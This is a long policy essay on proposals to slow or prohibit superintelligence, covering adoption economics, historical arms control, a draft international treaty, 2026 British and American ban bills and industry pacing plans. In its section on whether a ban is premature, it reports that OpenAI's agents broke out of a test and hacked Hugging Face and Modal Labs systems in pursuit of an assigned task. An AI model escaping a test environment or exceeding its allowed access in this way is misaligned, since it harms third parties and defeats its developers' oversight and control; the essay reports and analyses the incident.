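Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at a different rate in each sector. If that is impractical, governments could let low-risk sectors use it freely and bar it from the most dangerous ones until the risk of disaster has fallen enough.

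### What reverses the result

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-improving technology should then spread more quickly. They add that faster adoption may also be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Their most important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning from real use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond. In the earlier example, if ten years of waiting taught people nothing, they would face the same gamble with smaller benefits, worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = 22, compared with 40 for adopting at once.

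Gans's argument is convincing for harms that people can notice and correct, but not for a technology whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

Controlled tests could reveal some of a technology's risks with less danger than a full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow an AI system's immediate release or require a limited trial first. The regulator would then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that taxes alone would not work well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

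*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both use and waiting. In the model, a firm decides how far to expand a technology and can never scale it back. The regulator limits how much the firm may expand in each period and changes the limit as evidence comes in. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a "speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed outcome however much the firm knows and however far its interests differ from the public's, within the range they consider. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

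These models show what a single authority should do, but no such authority governs rival countries. A country that waits while others go ahead loses the benefits and may suffer the disaster anyway. The models' numbers are also rough. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, but the damage in their model, five times output, is far less than extinction. The case for going slowly when harm is large and permanent seems sound, but "about 40 years" is only an illustration.

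### Technologies that people delayed or dropped

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, challenged the common doubt that anyone can hold back a useful technology for long. Maas searched the public record for technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built, even though they looked promising and many people at the time thought they were inevitable.

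Some delays were accidental. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other delays came from government policy, quarrels between officials, or earlier choices that had drawn money and attention elsewhere.

Maas's list of abandoned projects includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

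Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made a similar argument in *Let's Think about Slowing Down AI* (2022). She gives examples of valuable technologies that people held back mainly because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research. One medical example is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

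One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were unprofitable or did not work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and a 10-gigaton bomb would have had no clear military use. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for touring and a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping.

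Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, and that some governments thought a project too costly or impossible. But he warns against assuming afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He also thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while machines that were never built get little attention.

Both points are fair, but each case needs checking. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather modification programmes of the Vietnam era, yet the American flights over Laos stopped in July 1972, almost five years before states began signing ENMOD. Grace's vaccine example answers the objection better, because the possible benefit was large and a regulator was clearly an obstacle. It also shows that restraint can be a mistake. These lists are good evidence that people sometimes turn down a technology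 they could have developed, but much weaker evidence that rivals would turn down one they thought decisive.

### Watts's six traits

Watts compared weapons that governments had tried to regulate, from poison and crossbows to nuclear bombs, and found six traits that help explain how those attempts turned out.

| Trait | Weapons that tend to resist regulation | Weapons that tend to tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
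| Effectiveness | They reach protected enemies or could win a war, like nuclear weapons | They add little, as armies found with gas |
| Novelty | Mixed record: submarines resisted early limits | Mixed record: governments accepted early rules on gas and germ weapons |
| Deployment | Armies already rely on them, as with landmines | Few armies have them yet, as with blinding lasers in 1995 |
| Medical compatibility | Field hospitals can treat the wounds, as with ordinary bullets | The wounds defeat normal treatment, as with fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
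| Disruptiveness | They threaten the leading powers, as crossbows threatened mounted nobles | Few clear examples |
| Notoriety | The public pays little attention | The public finds them repellent, as with poison |

Powerful states have the most reason to ban a disruptive weapon that threatens their position, and they often try, but weaker states then have a strong reason to keep it. Britain, for example, wanted to abolish submarines because they endangered its navy, and it failed.

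A weapon's novelty is the trait most directly relevant to preemptive governance, but the evidence on it is mixed. Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell, who found that soldiers readily accept weapons that resemble older ones but tend to distrust unfamiliar ones. If he is right, an early ban is more likely to succeed when the weapon seems strange to the people who would use it.

In Watts's account, politics, timing and personalities can outweigh all of the traits. Landmines, for example, were effective and already widespread, yet a long campaign made them notorious enough for most countries to give them up. States that refuse to ban a weapon may still accept limits on its use.

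### When arms control is desirable and feasible

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth draw on a similar history to argue that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. Whether states want it depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a war. For control to be feasible, states need a clear rule they can follow, a way to see whether others are following it, and a small enough number of countries that have to agree.

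Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states keep them because they are much more useful. But military value doesn't fully explain which weapons states give up, because most have given up gas even though it can still slow an army by forcing its soldiers to fight in masks. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation does more than the law to make states keep promises to give up a weapon in wartime. Syria's government used gas on its own people, who could not respond in kind.

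They also found that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon for some purposes. Early twentieth-century rules that let submarines and bombers attack only some targets collapsed in wartime. A total ban is easier to understand and leaves less room for excuses. But states may accept total bans mainly on weapons they hardly want, in which case the bans last because the weapons have little value to them, rather than because the wording is simple.

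Scharre and Lamberth recommend that rules for weapons that do not exist yet focus on what a weapon is meant to do, because nobody can predict its technical details. The ban on blinding lasers takes this approach, unlike the 1899 gas ban.

### Early rules as groundwork

Campaigners for early rules often compare a new weapon with an older one that people already find horrifying. In 1994 a Red Cross pamphlet compared blinding lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Existing rules can also support the case for a new one. When Britain defended its expanding bullets at The Hague in 1899, the chairman of the debate answered that the proposed ban resembled wording Britain had accepted at St Petersburg in 1868.

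Even a failed rule can be useful later. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorise them. No government adopted the rules, but the League of Nations cited them in the 1930s when it condemned air raids in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

This is a good reason not to dismiss an early rule when it first fails. It is also hard to test, because almost any failure can be called groundwork for a future success. The 1923 rules did not protect people in the cities bombed during the Second World War.

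### Inspections that reveal too much

Scharre and Lamberth note that the openness needed to reassure a rival may also show it where to strike. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason states make so few arms control agreements. Each side must see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without endangering the side being inspected. Otherwise, rivals will keep arming even if both would prefer a deal.

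Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. The Soviet fear of inspection under the Baruch Plan also fits this pattern.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains this with two variables. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

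Battleships in 1922 were easy to recognise from a distance, and uranium plants are separate enough for inspectors to go inside. Agreement is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike, because only intrusive inspection would work and no state would risk allowing it.

This explains more than military value does, because it can account for failures where both sides wanted limits. It also suggests a reason to act early, before a technology has spread through the economy. The software in autonomous drones already looks hard to restrict. But the two variables matter much less when one side is determined to have the weapon, as Stalin was in 1946.

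### The missing comparisons

Almost all of this research starts from cases where someone tried to restrain a technology or visibly gave one up. To measure what a ban achieves, researchers would also need to study similar technologies that nobody banned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, all abandoned radiological weapons without a treaty. If they had signed one first, that treaty would probably now be listed as a successful ban.

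There are also fewer independent cases than the lists suggest. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ancient taboo on poison helped the later bans on gas and germ weapons, and that the landmine treaty made the cluster munitions treaty easier to achieve. Counting each of these as a separate success exaggerates how often restraint works without an earlier taboo or ban to build on. The same few great powers also decided many of the outcomes, so a change in their relations could alter the pattern.

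Most of the arms control cases concern weapons, which few people buy and governments largely control, so they offer little guidance on a technology that is valuable to both armies and companies. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use no AI in war to nineteenth-century states promising to use no industrial technology, which no army could have done. They think limits on particular military uses are more realistic. Maas found that restraint was easier when a project had a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable products along the way and a single institution in charge. Those conditions are weak or absent for AI, which companies already sell at every stage of its development.

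## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, 2023–2026

Companies were already selling AI when campaigners first asked them to stop making it more powerful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they argued, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a later American bill, quotes this passage in support of a halt.

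The laboratories continued their work, and no government intervened. But politicians were starting to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that by that September the subject had come up in congressional hearings and at a meeting of the UN Security Council, but warned that claims that superintelligence would arrive soon were speculative and technically disputed.

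In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson among the signatories. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed.

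The 2023 letter asked companies to stop their next round of work for a fixed time. The 2025 statement targeted a kind of system that did not exist yet, and it set no date. Its signatories called for a prohibition, but the ban would end once two conditions were met, so it is closer to an open-ended moratorium. People could support it without giving up any AI they already used. But developers cannot be sure how capable a system will be before they train it, so a ban on superintelligence alone would be very hard to enforce.

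### The draft agreement of November 2025

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so most of the treaty's rules limit things that inspectors can measure.

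The most important limit applies to training, the process in which computers adjust the billions of numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times as many to train its V3 model. In 1922, the naval powers also agreed to limits below existing levels, which required them to scrap battleships.

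Under the draft, a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and data and check that developers used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would face a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall the downloaded copies, but they could try to stop people from greatly improving them.

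Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They set low limits because a limit that is too high could be disastrous, and they describe all their figures as guesses for negotiators to revise.

The second set of limits covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Under favourable assumptions, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need an impractical two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

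Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and register the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and still run existing AI services. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories that they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

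Limits on computing power would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less. The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. An international technical body would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

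The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other countries might join later. Proactive decisions would require consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

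Countries that did not join would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country were found working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Chips would be gathered into declared facilities partly so that other countries could disable them more easily. This makes preemptive action more practical than in Bostrom's assembler scenario, where the attackers might not have known where to strike, but no less dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons.

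Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest it could end once researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and protection against misuse. They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding the restrictions in stages.

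### Stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The draft borrows much of its structure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help them get any. The treaty has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own.

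Scher and colleagues consider that record unacceptable for superintelligence because they believe a single failure anywhere could kill everyone. They compare one superintelligence to a full-scale nuclear war, whereas the world has so far survived with nine countries holding nuclear weapons. A promise not to help others would be too weak, so members of the new agreement would also have to assist reasonable efforts to stop development elsewhere, or at least not obstruct them.

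The draft is stricter in a second way because of the risk of accidents. A company trying to make a slightly better AI might create something it could not control, whereas a country cannot build a nuclear weapon by mistake. Members would therefore have to avoid anything that "materially" advanced towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues contrast this with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which does not prohibit developing or testing them.

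Their argument for strictness is sound if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but strictness also makes the agreement much harder to achieve. Governments accepted the NPT partly because it let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas this draft would require the two leading AI powers to give up the most.

### Checking that countries comply

AI chips are easier to track than most dual-use equipment because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

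Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with the computing power of 10,000 H100s from their buildings, electricity use and public records. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 is well below what governments know they can detect from outside. Police and regulators inside each country would have to find the smaller clusters, and a government that wanted to cheat could tell them not to look.

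After locating the chips, inspectors need to determine how they are being used. The main task is to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question). In 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so inspectors could connect chips with slow cables that allowed inference but made large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power and heat, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

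These checks work best when the danger comes from making a new model. If an existing model could already do dangerous AI research, inspectors would have to examine what people asked it to do, and nobody knows how well that would work. This is the main practical reason for acting early.

Chips might eventually be designed to report how they are being used or to block forbidden work. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to resist a skilled government that was afraid of being caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Engineers might then need another year or two to fit them to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites, or the chips would have to be switched off.

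| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Where declared chips are | Undeclared chips, especially in small clusters | Possible quickly for large data centres |
| Tracking new chips | Where factories send their output | Chips already sold, and secret factories | Feasible while few companies make them |
| Site inspection | Whether chips are being used for large-scale training | Dangerous work that looks like ordinary inference | Possible, but intrusive and still poorly developed |
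| On-chip mechanisms | What distant chips are doing | Chips with disabled or outdated controls | Two to five years for secure versions |
| Intelligence gathering | Large hidden data centres | Small sites and advances in software | Agencies already do it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Governments could start soon |

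Forbidden research would be the hardest thing to detect, since a new training method can begin as an idea in someone's head. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which they find somewhat reassuring. Inspectors could interview these people, and governments could protect and reward those who reported violations. But the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden until Pasechnik defected, so a whistleblower may come forward too late.

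Military sites are another weak point. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive data centres because armies and intelligence agencies would not let foreigners watch everything they do. Coe and Vaynman's research on arms control suggests that a concession like this would be needed, but a government planning to cheat would naturally do so at one of these sites.

### The bills of 2026

In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, supported him and drafted a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September.

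ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state, covering any AI able to seriously damage British security by overpowering or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The courts would normally have forfeited models destroyed.

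Prosecutors would not have to wait for a superintelligence to appear, because the draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record their customers and report suspicious use.
- Skills, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technologies without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
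- "Accelerants", starting with AI that does AI research largely by itself. Deliberately pursuing this would carry the same penalties as developing superintelligence.

The Home Secretary could send inspectors into company premises, suspend work, and issue emergency orders lasting up to six months at a time. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least every six months. The law would not apply to work done wholly abroad.

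The rules on skills would probably greatly affect ordinary AI development. A model that gets better at finding security flaws for engineers to fix usually gets better at exploiting them too. The law could presume that the developer of such a model had created a substantial risk, although prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had been careless about that risk.

The government refused to support the bill but said it was considering narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time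 (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Sobel conceded in a PoliticsHome article that the bill alone might not produce an international agreement, but said it would force the government to face the threat.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would limit computing power by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centres. The ban would not by itself stop companies from training more powerful models in existing centres.

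On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a direct ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it in two ways. One definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

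The second definition is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system that only equals people could qualify. A court might well decide that it already covered some of the leading models of 2026. The bill would need a narrower definition unless it was meant to ban those models too.

Sanders and Casar also want to pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules and started reviewing models. The agency would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means being dissolved. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill would make the ban on superintelligence permanent, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,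 from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Banning something nobody can define

The campaign's critics include people who want AI to be regulated. In June 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, replied in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height. He argued that no test separates today's AI from superintelligence, or dangerous research from harmless research, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take the most advanced existing systems off the market.

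Supporters of a ban have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence. The draft treaty refers to destroying humanity, the British bill refers to defeating the authorities, and the American bill refers partly to equalling human ability. Another British proposal, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, adds the power to upset international stability.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments can enforce a ban without measuring intelligence. Inspectors can count chips and arithmetic operations, and the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants proposed a similar rule, treating any unauthorised uranium mine as a danger signal.

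This answers the practical side of Kaplan's objection, but he is right that such a ban would prohibit much more than superintelligence. Its supporters have to justify giving up many systems that would probably have been safe. Kaplan exaggerates when he says existing systems would have to be given up too, since the draft would let people keep using them.

### Whether a ban is premature

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, made the best-known case for waiting to regulate AI while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that AI was not yet clever enough to need regulation and that early rules would stifle competition, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. This argument is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may also protect the companies that already dominate a technology.

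Kaplan adds that AI cannot improve itself without limit. A programmer can cut a web page's loading time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second, but the page can never arrive before someone requests it. Kaplan is right that there are limits, but a process can go far past human ability before it reaches them.

Kaplan also argues that computers have no goals except those people give them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan points out that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes the same incident as more than 1,000 agents coordinating to break the company's restrictions, and adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

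The incident gives supporters of a ban a stronger argument than Kaplan allows. Scher and colleagues worry that a very capable system could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, even if it never wakes up or comes to hate people. The agents at OpenAI did little lasting damage, but they pursued an assigned goal by means their makers had not wanted.

The reply to LeCun is that there may be no clear warning before it is too late. Developers cannot predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and every year of delay puts more chips in more places. That September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* similarly urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". People who don't believe in superintelligence can also support intervention. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist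 Cal Newport argues that governments should act because the companies chasing it run reckless experiments.

LeCun's claim that AI was too weak to regulate is hard to defend after the events of 2026, but that does not mean governments should adopt a ban lasting decades. Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive is a good reason to set up registers and inspections now, but a weaker reason to fix exact limits before anyone has tried them.

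### Better software and weaker limits

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would need only 10²² by about 2030, and someone could then train it in a week on 16 unregistered chips.

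Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, is thought to have cut computing needs about sevenfold. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such discovery, and a new kind of AI that hardly needed specialised chips would defeat the system altogether.

Scher and colleagues agree with this objection, which is why they propose restricting research. They admit that such restrictions are usually a bad idea, but the alternative would be to keep lowering the limits until inspectors had to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

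The draft's research ban has an American precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. It is also easier to keep physicists from publishing bomb designs than to stop software engineers around the world from looking for cheaper ways to train AI. The ban is probably the weakest part of the draft, and the rest depends on it working at least fairly well.

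### Rivals who cheat

If one country stops, others may overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that can put pressure on everyone else.

Kaplan doubts that such a coalition could catch cheats. He writes that a large data centre may be processing orders for Amazon or streaming films, and that assuming it is building superintelligence is like assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. That is a fair criticism of relying on satellite pictures, but AI chips have recognisable parts, such as unusually large amounts of fast memory, and the draft would put inspectors inside data centres.

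Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that governments have little reason to cheat on a ban on superintelligence, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). If every government believed this, the ban would be much easier to keep than one on nuclear weapons, which are useful to the countries that own them.

However, a government might believe it could control superintelligence when others could not, and so expect an enormous military advantage from being the only one to break the agreement. Inspections might not deter such a government any more than they would have deterred Stalin in 1946. Browne's argument therefore depends on scientists persuading rival governments of the danger, which they had not done by the end of 2026.

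Breakout would also be quick. Members would keep their chips, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run straight away. Destroying the chips and chip factories might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on rapid detection and a strong response. They concede that leaders might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it because they suspect a secret project.

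### The lives that AI might save

Kaplan thinks the benefits of AI are much better established than the danger. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to cut the economic and social harm from accidents by 80% to 90%. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. He argues that other AI would be the best protection if AI became dangerous.

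The draft would allow self-driving cars, medical tools and existing chatbots, so supporters can fairly say it would keep many of these benefits. It would still sacrifice any discoveries that more powerful general-purpose systems might have made. On using AI as a defence, Scher and colleagues answer that attackers may get a new ability before defenders are ready, and that some attacks may always be cheaper than protection.

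Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on the estimated danger of superintelligence and on how many deaths the delay would cause. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that a halt removes the risk completely. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the halt saves about 800 million lives on average. If the delay causes a million deaths a year, the halt could last about 800 years before it lost more lives than it saved. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes, and if AI could have prevented half of those deaths, the limit falls to about 27 years.

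With a 0.1% chance of extinction, the same halt would save 8 million lives on average. The halt would be worthwhile for about eight years in the first case and only about three months in the second. These estimates leave out future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for waiting. They also assume that the halt works. A halt that only moved the research into secret laboratories might save nobody. Supporters and critics can agree about the value of medicine and still disagree about a ban, because Kaplan considers extinction far-fetched and Scher and colleagues think even a 10% risk is intolerable.

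### Who would hold the power

Any ban would give somebody great power over a valuable technology. Under the draft, the United States and China could each block a policy that every other member wanted, and they would decide who else joined the council. Officials would monitor data centres and track researchers. Tabarrok's objection to Bostrom's panopticon applies here on a smaller scale, because a government that controlled the permitted AI would have a reason to keep the restrictions after the danger had passed.

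Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think continuing to develop AI would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the officials' authority to narrow purposes, sharing control among countries and making decisions public.

Their comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. If it is decades away or impossible, the ban would concentrate power to prevent something that was not going to happen. The monitoring would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's, since it would mostly concern large clusters of chips and, at most, tens of thousands of specialists. It would become more intrusive if software kept improving, because officials would have to watch smaller computers and many more people.

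## Slowing, agreed limits and deterrence for advanced AI, 2025–2026

Governments and companies that do not want a ban could still slow AI development, or agree on limits that new models must not pass without better safeguards. In 2026 these ideas won support from people who build AI, including the heads of some leading companies. Under a 2025 proposal, rival states would instead deter one another from pursuing dangerous projects by being ready to sabotage them.

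### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 signatories warned that their employers could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

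They wanted government help because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if none did. One signatory said people must build the tools "before we need them".

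A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in and said its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. The incident was the kind of shock that Renic thinks is sometimes necessary before new rules are adopted.

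The AI employees who signed the letter did not promise to stop any of their work, whereas the biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974 gave up experiments of their own. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but said only that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

### Amodei's plan

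Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought that point had arrived. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November he outlined a law to bring this about in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Under his plan, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, to check that its safeguards worked as described. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use or release.

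The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn does the same. He points out that companies have used AI in small ways to improve their models for years, so a complete ban would make little sense. He fears the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human understanding or intervention. He proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and that a government agency be able to lengthen the wait.

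Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would give up great benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes developers can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. He also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

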